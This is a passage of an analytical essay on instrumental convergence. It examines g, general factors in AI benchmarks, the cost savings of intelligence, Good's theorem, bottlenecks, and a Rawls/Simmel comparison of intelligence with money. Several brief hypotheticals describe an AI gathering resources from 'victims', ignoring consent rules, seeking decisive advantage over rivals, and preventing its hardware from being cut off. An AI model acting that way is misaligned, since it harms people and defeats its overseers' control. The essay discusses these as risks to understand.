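The British psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, researchers have since found positive correlations between scores on different mental tests in many cultures and populations. Spearman called the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence.

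A standard way to measure how much the tests have in common is to look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If ten tests were unrelated, the first factor would account for 10 per cent of the variance in scores. If every pair correlated at 0.45, it would account for about 50 per cent, which is close to what psychologists find. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives about half for the large human test batteries, which typically have 11 to 17 parts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent, and a review cited in *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions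 Using Latent Profile Analysis* gives 41 to 64 per cent. Krakauer also reports that the factors from independently constructed batteries correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

Psychologists disagree about whether *g* causes these correlations or only summarises them. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, a later defender of the theory, identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson had shown by 1916 that test scores could correlate without *g* if the tests drew on overlapping sets of mental processes. For example, suppose the mind contains 100 unrelated processes, each test draws on a random 50 of them, and a test score is the sum of a person's abilities in those 50. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten tests,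 the formula gives the first component 55 per cent of the variance, even though nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to general intelligence.

Another theory, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow during childhood, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* argues that researchers often conflate the statistical *g* with whatever mechanism in the brain produces it, when the correlations are the basic fact and *g* is one interpretation of them. A large general factor doesn't settle whether a single mechanism produces it. The same review found that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in measures of personality, and few people would infer from this that personality is a single thing that some people have more of.

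Which theory is right matters for the premise about ability. If *g* is a cause, improving it would help with everything. If Thomson was right, improving one process helps only with the tasks that use it, so someone who wanted to be better at everything would have to improve many processes. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between abilities grew weaker. This is easier to explain if people can improve some abilities without improving the others, although changes in schooling or in how people take tests might also produce it.

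A common factor describes differences between people, so it is limited evidence about any one person's abilities. If everyone had identical skills, the tests would reveal no common factor, however versatile people were. Intelligence tests also contain only tasks that people can do, as Chollet points out, so even a very large factor would not show how far human ability extends beyond those tasks.

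### One dimension in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have applied the same methods to benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a single capability number *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

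The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and each benchmark has its own slope, *α*. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model scores 88 per cent if its capability is two units above the difficulty and 12 per cent if it is two units below.

Ho and colleagues say that capability is not one-dimensional. They assumed a single number for simplicity and did not set out to test the assumption. Still, one number per model fits well. The formula explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. *Messier* (2026) used a similar formula to rank 74 models on a different collection of agent benchmarks, which require models to carry out tasks. The ranking correlated at 0.84 with an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues.

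Other researchers measured how much one dimension explains. The research group Epoch AI used the data behind that index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used other collections of data, as did Krakauer. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a public leaderboard that includes four benchmarks of paid or practical work.

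| Analysis | Data | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
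| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Most of these figures are higher than the human ones, but the comparison is misleading because the models were released at different times, and old models are worse than new ones at nearly everything. This makes their scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged six to sixteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu measured the first factor's share of only the variance that benchmarks have in common, and it fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero. A substantial common factor probably remains after the correction, but it is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

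The factor may also be weakening. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64 per cent. Four models are too few to support a conclusion. Their scores can vary along at most three dimensions, so the largest component must account for at least a third of the variance.

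Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests miss. The work benchmarks formed no separate factor and correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. A model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variance in a held-out work benchmark. Three factors predicted 81 per cent, but this advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. This suggests that a model that is better at exam questions is usually better at office tasks too.

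Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would explain so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. This resembles the old dispute about *g*, except that here the correlations might arise because a company pays for work on every ability.

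Some evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a smaller second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, with high scores for practical computer tasks and low ones for vision and mathematics. The strength matches Anthropic's focus on coding and did not carry over fully to other fields. In a follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI found that the pattern in coding had persisted across most generations, though the gap in mathematics might be narrowing. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement carried over to other fields by itself. Epoch AI considers none of this conclusive. Both explanations are probably partly true, since training on web text once let general language models beat specialised ones at many language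 tasks.

### Strong at mathematics, weaker at freelance work

Even if scores on different tests are highly correlated, one model can be superb at one thing and mediocre at another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, as the news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

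The two scores are consistent with a single capability number. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, the formula of Ho and colleagues would fit both scores exactly by rating the freelance projects about five units more difficult than the mathematics. But in Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent on the freelance projects, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. If Claude Fable 5.2 were also clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the mathematics, no single number per model could account for both results.

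For an agent with a goal, though, the absolute level matters more than the ranking. Even if GPT-6 Astra is near the top of both tables, it is more useful to someone who wants a theorem proved than to someone who wants an animated film made. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's ability on tasks with verifiable answers and its ability on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a computer can mark millions of practice answers in mathematics, while a person needs some time to judge a film.

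The history of these two benchmarks fits their description. When FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Three months later, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Both scores were close to zero, and they are now far apart because mathematics advanced faster. The best freelance score has still risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

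### How general the ability has to be

The argument about AI doesn't require universal intelligence, and it can hold even if no single ability underlies a model's various skills. Most goals that people or machines might have involve some of the same activities, such as forecasting, writing software, persuading people and keeping a long project on course. A system good at these would be useful for curing diseases and for counting sand, whether its skills came from one source or from twenty separate training programmes. Even if the system were bad at poetry, the first premise would still hold in a slightly weaker form, with a set of skills in place of one ability.

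The claim that almost any agent has reason to want *more* intelligence depends more heavily on which world we live in. In the deep world, the chess player and the sand counter would want the same improvement, whereas in the contingent world the chess player would want to be better at chess and the sand counter better at statistics. Advice to become more intelligent would then be about as vague as advice to own better tools. Both would still want the skills that nearly every goal uses, but improving only those would not help an agent much in other areas, so each improvement would have to be worth the resources it took.

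Gathering resources is itself an open-ended task. An agent that wanted money or computing power would have to find customers or victims, deal with setbacks and notice when a plan was failing, without anyone telling it whether it was right. A model's score on freelance projects is therefore better evidence that it could gather resources than its score in mathematics, though a freelance client has already decided what needs doing.

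## How intelligence lowers the cost of a goal, and when more of it is worth having

Prediction and planning can help an agent reach a goal with fewer resources. The agent can work out which plans will fail before trying them, notice a more efficient plan, learn more from each trial, or invent a tool.

### Testing plans in thought

Suppose one plan in 1,000 would achieve a goal, and trying a plan costs $10. An agent that can't tell good plans from bad ones will need 1,000 trials on average, costing $10,000. A more intelligent agent imagines carrying out each plan and recognises 99 per cent of the bad ones as hopeless. Out of every 1,000 plans, it keeps the good one and about ten bad ones, so it needs about 11 trials, costing about $110.

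More generally, let *p* be the fraction of plans that would work, *f* the fraction of bad plans that the agent fails to rule out, and *h* the fraction of good plans that it keeps. Then

expected trials = 1 + *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*h* × *p*)

This formula does not depend on what the goal is, so the plans could be drug molecules, chess moves or ways of sampling a beach. But the agent's model of the world has to cover the subject. A chess player who knows no chemistry would reject good and bad molecules at the same rate, so *f* would equal *h* and the expected number of trials would go back to 1,000. Wrongly rejecting good plans also raises the number of trials. If the more intelligent agent threw out half of them, it would need about 21 trials instead of 11.

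Thinking also costs money. The agent has to consider 1,000 plans, on average, before it finds a good one. If considering a plan costs $1, the total comes to $1,110, which is still much less than the cost of trying plans at random. If it costs more than about $9.89, the agent would do better to try plans at random.

The benefit of further improvement depends on how much the agent wants to achieve. The table leaves out the cost of thinking.

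| Bad plans ruled out | Average trials | Cost of one success | Successes for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 101 | $1,009 | 10 |
| 99% | 11 | $110 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 2 | $20 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 1.1 | $11 | 909 |

An agent that needs only one success saves almost $9,000 by learning to rule out 90 per cent of bad plans, but only $9 by going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. An agent that wants as many successes as possible from a budget of $10,000 gains only nine from the first improvement and about 409 from the second. So the returns to intelligence can fall quickly for a capped goal while still rising for an open-ended one. Even with perfect foresight, though, the agent can't get more than 1,000 successes from that budget unless it makes each trial cheaper.

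### Cheaper plans, better experiments and new tools

An agent that already has a workable plan can look for a cheaper one. Suppose workable plans cost between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. On average, a plan picked at random costs $50, the cheapest of four costs $20, and the cheapest of 99 costs $1. Weather forecasting is a recent example of finding a less demanding method. Physics-based models calculate how the air will move, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need orders of magnitude less computation.

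Intelligence also helps an agent learn from fewer trials, as Ana did when she found the broken segment of her cable by halving. Suppose a laboratory has to find which of 1,000 blood samples are infected, and about one in 100 is. It can divide the samples into groups of ten, test a mixture of a little blood from each sample in a group, and test the ten separately only if the mixture is positive. This takes about 196 tests on average, instead of 1,000. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to help biologists in a similar way, by learning enough from a first round of experiments to focus the second on the key questions.

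Amodei expects even more from new tools. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same people tend to make several of them, often with little money, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

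The delay with CRISPR is good evidence that ideas were scarce, although scientists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the bacterial system does. The repeated successes of a few people are weaker evidence. A scientist who has made one great discovery usually gets a better laboratory and better students, so the next discovery may owe as much to resources as to talent.

Acquiring a tool takes resources, and Bostrom adds that learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment do too. Suppose a $500 machine would cut the cost of each trial in the search for a plan from $10 to $5. An agent that needs 1,000 trials would save $5,000 and should buy the machine, but one that needs only 11 would save $55 and should not. An agent that predicts well needs fewer trials, so it may have little left to gain from a better tool, and the savings from different uses of intelligence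 can't just be added together.

### Preparing for an unknown task

Even an agent that knows exactly what it wants may not know which problems it will have to solve. The sand counter's next difficulty could be a storm, a broken scale or an angry landowner. This uncertainty makes general improvements in ability more attractive.

Suppose an agent will face one of ten tasks, all equally likely and requiring the same amount of resources, and has to prepare before it learns which. A general upgrade would reduce the resources needed for any of the tasks by 20 per cent. A specialised tool would reduce them by 80 per cent for one task and not at all for the other nine, so its expected reduction is 8 per cent. If the upgrade and the tool take the same amount of resources to acquire, the agent should choose the upgrade.

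The tool is the better choice once its task has more than a one in four chance of coming up, and an agent that can wait to see the task before choosing should wait. The tool can also be the better choice when its task is much more expensive than the others. If the tool's task costs $1,000 and each of the others costs $100, the tool saves $80 on average and the upgrade saves $38.

The case for preparing broadly also depends on whether one improvement can raise many abilities at once without taking too many resources. AI benchmark scores do not settle whether one improvement can have such a broad effect. The case is much weaker if an agent has to acquire ten skills separately, using resources for each, to save 20 per cent on ten tasks.

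### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it chooses. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

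Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the proof with a race between two horses, A and B. A gambler can refuse to bet or can bet on either horse, winning $1 if it wins and losing $2 if it doesn't. The horses seem equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of −$0.50 and the gambler should refuse. But A has a 75 per cent chance of winning in rain, B has a 75 per cent chance in sunshine, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. A gambler who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the favoured horse and expect to win $0.25.

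In symbols, if *e* stands for each thing the agent might learn and *a* for each option,

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*)

On the left, the agent picks the best option separately for every possible *e*, while on the right it has to pick one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can still choose what it would have chosen without the information. Torsell notes that the two sides are equal only when one option is best whatever the agent learns. If the gambler had lost $10 on a wrong bet instead of $2, refusing to bet would have been best in any weather, and the forecast would have been worth nothing.

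The theorem is about information rather than intelligence, but the two are related. Good treated consulting one's existing records as a kind of observation. Tarsney also counts improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has as gains in information. An agent that gains information in either way keeps all its old strategies and may gain new ones, whatever its final goal. This extension is reasonable, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The ideal agent in Good's model already draws every conclusion that follows from its evidence, so it would have no use for better reasoning.

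Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will respond to the information correctly. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives two examples of agents that can't be certain. One is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of any experimental result. The other is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option.

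Less dramatic doubts can have the same effect. Suppose the gambler might mix up which horse does well in rain and then bet on the wrong one, which has an expected value of −$1.25. If *q* is the probability of a mix-up, hearing the forecast is worth $0.25 − $1.50 × *q*, which is negative when *q* is more than one in six. Neth argues that even an agent that always reasons correctly should not be certain that it will continue to, since it might, for example, have a stroke. He thinks this can explain why some people reasonably refuse medical tests.

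An agent that is considering altering its own mind has to trust that the altered version will still reason well and will use its new ability for the same goal. If it has reason to doubt either, it could refuse an upgrade even if the upgrade took no resources.

Learning systems can do worse with more information. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the large-scale variables in a simplified model of the atmosphere. The networks trained on complete data, including fast, small-scale changes, made forecasts about seven times worse than those trained only on the large-scale variables at longer intervals. An ideal agent would have ignored the extra data if it did not help, but these networks also learned the rapid growth of small errors.

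### Reasons to stay ignorant

Tarsney observes that information is never, or almost never, free. Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent might not want more knowledge or intelligence.

When more intelligence is not worth having, the most common reason is that learning takes time and effort, and storing and processing what has been learned takes memory and energy. The larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has little left to decide, and it digests part of its own brain.

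Some knowledge would not change any decision. Someone who always takes the train has no use for traffic reports, however accurate. Expert advice can also replace most of the knowledge an agent would otherwise need. A patient with a rash sees a doctor, which is much cheaper than going to medical school. The patient still needs enough judgement to tell a good doctor from a bad one, and must be able to trust the doctor to act in the patient's interest. In such cases, an agent has reason to want good decisions, but not necessarily to make them with its own abilities.

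Ignorance can be useful when other agents respond to what you know. A shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't be frightened into opening it, and robbers who know this have less reason to try. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes another case. A psychologist who can predict how you would choose between a black box and a white one has put $1 in the box you would take. Someone then offers you a free note that names the box with the money, and the note is 90 per cent reliable. You are sure to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you read it, you will follow its advice and have only a 90 per cent chance. The information makes you worse off because the psychologist had already put the money in the box you would have chosen without it.

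An agent may also prefer not knowing something for its own sake. The same work gives the example of a reader about to start a crime novel who would rather not learn who the villain is. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, who give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

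Some of these exceptions weaken the third premise more than others. Every agent always has to use resources to gain ability or knowledge, and much knowledge is useless for any given goal. Far fewer agents prefer suspense or face a mind-reading psychologist. Commitments matter more than these rare cases because agents that bargain or make threats often benefit from limiting what they can know or do.

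### What intelligence has to wait for

Amodei uses an idea from economics to explain why a very intelligent system would not solve every problem at once. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and an extra pilot adds little if every plane already has one. Similarly, how much extra intelligence helps depends on whether intelligence or something else is in short supply. He lists five other things that might limit progress: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, a lack of cooperation from people and institutions, and the laws of physics.

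Drug development shows how slow physical processes limit the returns to intelligence. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. Suppose six of those years are spent deciding what to try and nine are spent waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. An AI system that thought a thousand times faster would cut the six years to about two days but would still need the other nine years.

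Greater intelligence could reduce the number of drugs that fail in human trials, though. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives pass rates of about 70 per cent for phase 1, 33 per cent for phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent for phase 3. Only 6 or 7 per cent of drugs pass all three, so developers have to test about 16 for each one that succeeds. This is another search for a working plan, in which each attempt is very expensive. With perfect predictions, developers would need to test only one drug, but phase 3 would still take one to four years.

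In drug development, AI has so far helped most in phase 1 trials, where there is least to gain. Bilodeau reports that the few AI-discovered drugs to reach human trials have tended to do better in this phase, which mainly tests safety and dosage, but that the advantage may not last. Even if every drug passed phase 1, only about 9 per cent would pass all three phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the treatment did not get beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest was zasocitinib, on which the agency is due to decide in early 2027, but people dispute how much AI contributed to it. This record is weak evidence about current AI systems, because drugs that finish trials in 2026 come from research done years earlier with much weaker AI.

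Predictions that a lack of data will limit progress have been less reliable. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and that may well be a real limit. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, and AI models now do it with about 40. An apparent shortage of data can be a shortage of good methods for using it, and it is hard to tell which until someone finds a better method.

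Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a forecaster has to halve the initial error to see two days further ahead, and divide it by about 1,000 to see 20 days further. In the atmosphere, reducing the initial error helps even less because the smallest errors grow fastest. Meteorologists have therefore long believed that nobody can forecast the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead.

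Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this limit. Using an AI weather model called GraphCast, they searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would have improved its forecasts for 2020. The changes reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and some skill remained after 33 days. But the search relied on knowing how the weather had turned out. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, the improvement was at most 21 per cent, which suggests that much of the original gain came from cancelling out GraphCast's mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in advance. Real AI forecasts in the study by Hassanzadeh and colleagues were useful for about nine days. Amodei's prediction that even very powerful AI would see only slightly further into a chaotic system has held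 up so far, although the two-week limit now looks less certain.

Physical laws are stricter, but they limit what an agent can do more than what it can work out. Amodei points out that nobody can unstir a pudding. For a related reason, running the equations of the atmosphere backwards fails badly, because tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI model that could infer the weather up to 6.5 days in the past from today's weather. The model learned which large-scale patterns tend to come before others, without reversing any physical process.

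Human institutions are the limit whose strength depends most on the agent's goals. Amodei blames regulation or misplaced fear for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight, and thinks that clinical trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy. He assumes that a well-designed AI system would still respect the law and people's wishes. A system that did not care about them would have to follow only the rules that people could enforce. In a clinical trial, it could skip the consent forms, but it would still have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond. Lists of bottlenecks written for law-abiding systems may therefore overstate how much institutions would slow a dangerous one.

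Mathematics has few of these bottlenecks, since a proof requires no patients and a computer can often check it. This is probably another reason AI models do so much better at mathematics than at freelance projects. Amodei also expects many bottlenecks to ease over time. A more intelligent system might replace an animal test with a test on cells, or design the instrument that collects the missing data. Its intelligence would therefore help it less in its first year than over several decades.

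### When an upgrade pays for itself

Carter and Pritchard, in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, say people have a "pro tanto" reason to improve their minds, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The third premise can't be much stronger than this if it is to hold for agents in general. Almost any agent that still has something to achieve, and whose choices affect whether it succeeds, has some reason to want better judgement. The strength of that reason depends on how much time and other resources the improvement takes and how often the agent will use it.

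Ruling out 99 per cent of bad plans instead of 90 per cent, when searching for a working one, saves about $899 per success. If that improvement costs $2,000, it is worth buying for an agent that needs three successes but not for one that needs two. Similarly, a chess player who only wants to win tomorrow's match has little time to benefit from a long course of study, while one who wants to win as many games as possible over the next 50 years should study a great deal now. Open-ended goals and long lives therefore strengthen the reason to become more intelligent. That reason is weaker when expert help is cheap or when the bottleneck is something other than thinking.

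Bostrom describes a case in which an agent would have an extremely strong reason to increase its intelligence. The agent has a fairly open-ended goal and might be able to become the first superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. That would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which it could use to shape the future as it liked. The value of an upgrade in this case comes mostly from getting ahead of rivals, so it depends on whether the agent can turn a lead in intelligence into control before bottlenecks or competitors get in the way. Amodei's list gives some reason to doubt that this would happen quickly.

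AI systems have another reason to upgrade, one that people mostly lack. Every doctor has to go through medical school, but developers can train a model once and run many copies. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it. If a million copies shared a goal and each needed one success, the $2,000 improvement would cost a fifth of a cent per copy and save each copy $899.

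## How far intelligence resembles money

An agent that weighs what an upgrade requires against what it will save is treating intelligence as an investment. Most people already accept that money is worth having whatever one's plans, so if intelligence resembles money in the right ways, the third premise looks safe. The comparison also lets us use economists' studies of what people do when they suddenly have more money as evidence.

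### Wanted whatever else one wants

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that wealth can't be the highest good because people want it for the sake of something else, and he grouped it with flutes and other instruments. He did not put reason in that group, because he thought people choose it partly for itself and would choose it even if nothing came of it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) counted both wealth and intelligence as primary goods, meaning things "that every rational man is presumed to want" because they are normally useful whatever his plan of life. He classed rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth as social primary goods, and health, vigour, intelligence and imagination as natural ones. The distinction depends on how directly a society's main institutions control who has each good. A government can transfer money from one person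 to another, but it can't do the same with intelligence. It can only influence how much intelligence people develop, for example through schools.

Rawls used primary goods in a thought experiment about justice. People choose the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their intelligence or what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they can still choose sensibly because they know they will need primary goods and would normally prefer more of them to less. Someone trying to predict what a machine with an unknown goal will do seems to be in a similar position, because money and intelligence will probably help the machine whatever its goal is.

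This is the analogy at its strongest, but it may not extend to machines. People behind the veil favour general-purpose means because they don't know their goals, just as an agent that doesn't know its next task may prefer a general upgrade to a specialised tool. A machine may know its own goal even if its observers don't, and then it has reason to want money or intelligence only if they are a good way to reach that goal.

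A thing can be useful for every plan and still not be worth maximising, because getting more of it takes time that the plan needs. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reads Rawls as defining social primary goods as resources that a person necessarily wants to maximise, whatever their goals. That definition is too strong for general-purpose means in general.

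### Plans that money does not serve

Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel both objected in 1973 that primary goods do not serve all plans of life equally. Piper summarises their objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book. Schwartz argued that if people behind the veil prefer more wealth to less, they will help create a society based on this preference. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic plans over those that depend on how people relate to one another. Money is very useful to someone who wants to sail around the world alone, but less useful to someone who wants to live in a village where neighbours help each other for nothing. It could even spoil that arrangement if the neighbours began to charge.

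In a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls justified the list of primary goods differently, as what people need as free and equal citizens who can act on a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. He wrote that the list does not depend on a survey of people's final goals, which might find few or none in common. He also thought it neither possible nor desirable to help everyone achieve their goals, whatever they are, since some people might want to oppress others.

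The essay also considers two people with equal incomes. One is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines. Rawls replied that citizens can adjust their tastes to the income they can expect, so it would be unfair to give the wine lover more. Even if this is a good answer about justice, an extra $1,000 is still worth much more to the wine lover. A machine might also be unable or unwilling to adjust its goal.

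Rawls's later account doesn't support claims about machines, because it relies on a moral ideal of citizenship that a paperclip-making AI need not share. Schwartz and Nagel attacked his original definition, which is the one that resembles instrumental convergence. Their objections only partly weaken the case for convergence, since "almost any goal" allows exceptions. The exceptions matter more if developers can choose them. If a company managed to give a system a goal like the villager's, it would matter little that most other possible goals favour wealth.

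### Comparing the two property by property

Money and intelligence could both be useful for almost everything and still behave very differently.

| Property | Money | A person's intelligence | An AI system's intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used up by use | Yes | No, but thinking takes time | No, but running the system takes computer time |
| Transferable | Yes, at once | Only through teaching, which is slow | Yes, by copying files |
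| Storable | Yes, though inflation erodes it | Skills last for years, but an unused hour is gone | Files last, but unused computer time is gone |
| Divisible | Almost perfectly | Hardly | Partly, by giving it more or less computer time |
| Value depends on what others have | Yes | Mainly for competitive goals | Mainly for competitive goals |
| Dependent on institutions | Yes | Not much | On whoever controls the hardware and electricity |

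Using intelligence does not use it up, so a person can apply it to one goal after another, whereas she has to divide her money between them. She also does not need to save intelligence for an emergency.

Two people can't spend the same dollar, but one person can become more intelligent without making anyone else less so. An agent that wanted only intelligence would therefore have no reason to take other people's, but it would come into conflict with them over the processors, electricity or money it needed to improve.

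Rawls's 1982 essay describes income and wealth as all-purpose means with an exchange value. A dollar can buy a haircut or help pay for a bridge because its owner can hand it to someone else. Intelligence has no exchange value in this sense, although its owner can work for wages. People can also pay to use someone else's intelligence, as a patient does with a doctor, but this doesn't make them any cleverer. Trade therefore lets people turn intelligence into money and money into the use of intelligence, but imperfectly, since a clever person with no customers earns nothing.

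Another difference is that everyone can benefit when everyone becomes more intelligent, but not when everyone simply gets more money. Suppose ten islanders have $10 each and spend it all on the 100 loaves for sale. A loaf costs $1, and each islander gets ten. If everyone's money doubles, the price rises to $2 and each still gets ten. If everyone instead becomes better at planning, and the same work produces 200 loaves, each gets 20. Wealth in the broader sense, which includes ovens and fields, is closer to intelligence in this respect.

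When goals conflict, the value of an agent's intelligence depends on how it compares with its rivals'. If both players in a chess match improve equally, their chances stay about the same. The people behind Rawls's veil do not envy one another and care only about how much they have in absolute terms, but an agent with rivals cares about its lead, so it has reason to keep improving as long as its rivals do.

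Money also works only while other people accept it. Banknotes don't help a castaway, but a castaway who plans well will have a drier shelter. No institution can freeze a person's ability to plan the way a bank can freeze an account.

### What changes for software

Several of these differences shrink when the intelligence belongs to a computer program. The owner of a trained model can copy it, and can also pay for more computer time so that the model can consider more options or check its answer. Intelligence then has something like a price per unit, and a buyer can choose how much to use on each problem.

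Machine intelligence is beginning to look like what Rawls called a social primary good. A government or a company could decide who gets how much of it, which nobody can do with the intelligence in people's heads. An AI system also loses the use of its own intelligence when someone cuts off its power, so its access to hardware can be confiscated like a bank balance unless the system can prevent it.

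But adding copies of a mind does not reliably add ability in the way that adding banknotes adds money. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three such models would be right about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but still only 80 per cent of the time if they were copies that always made the same mistakes. Many copies can do many jobs at once, but a thousand may still fail at a problem that one cannot solve. Software makes intelligence easier to buy, move and ration, but it does not make one unit of intelligence interchangeable with another.

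### How a means becomes an end

The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that money was the purest tool because it has no use in itself. Waggish (2014), in *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money*, quotes his explanation of how such a tool can become a goal. Money always has more possible uses than any one purchase, and people can come to value those possibilities more than anything they might buy. Simmel observed that a rich man has influence through what he could do as well as what he does. The German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means ability.

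Simmel's extreme case is the miser, who loves money and gives up the use of it. Simmel thought this love was unusually safe from disappointment. Most things turn out differently from what we hoped once we own them, but money has no hidden qualities, so the miser gets exactly what he expected. In a more common version that Simmel also described, people need more and more steps to reach their goals as work becomes more specialised, and they concentrate on the steps until they lose sight of the purpose.

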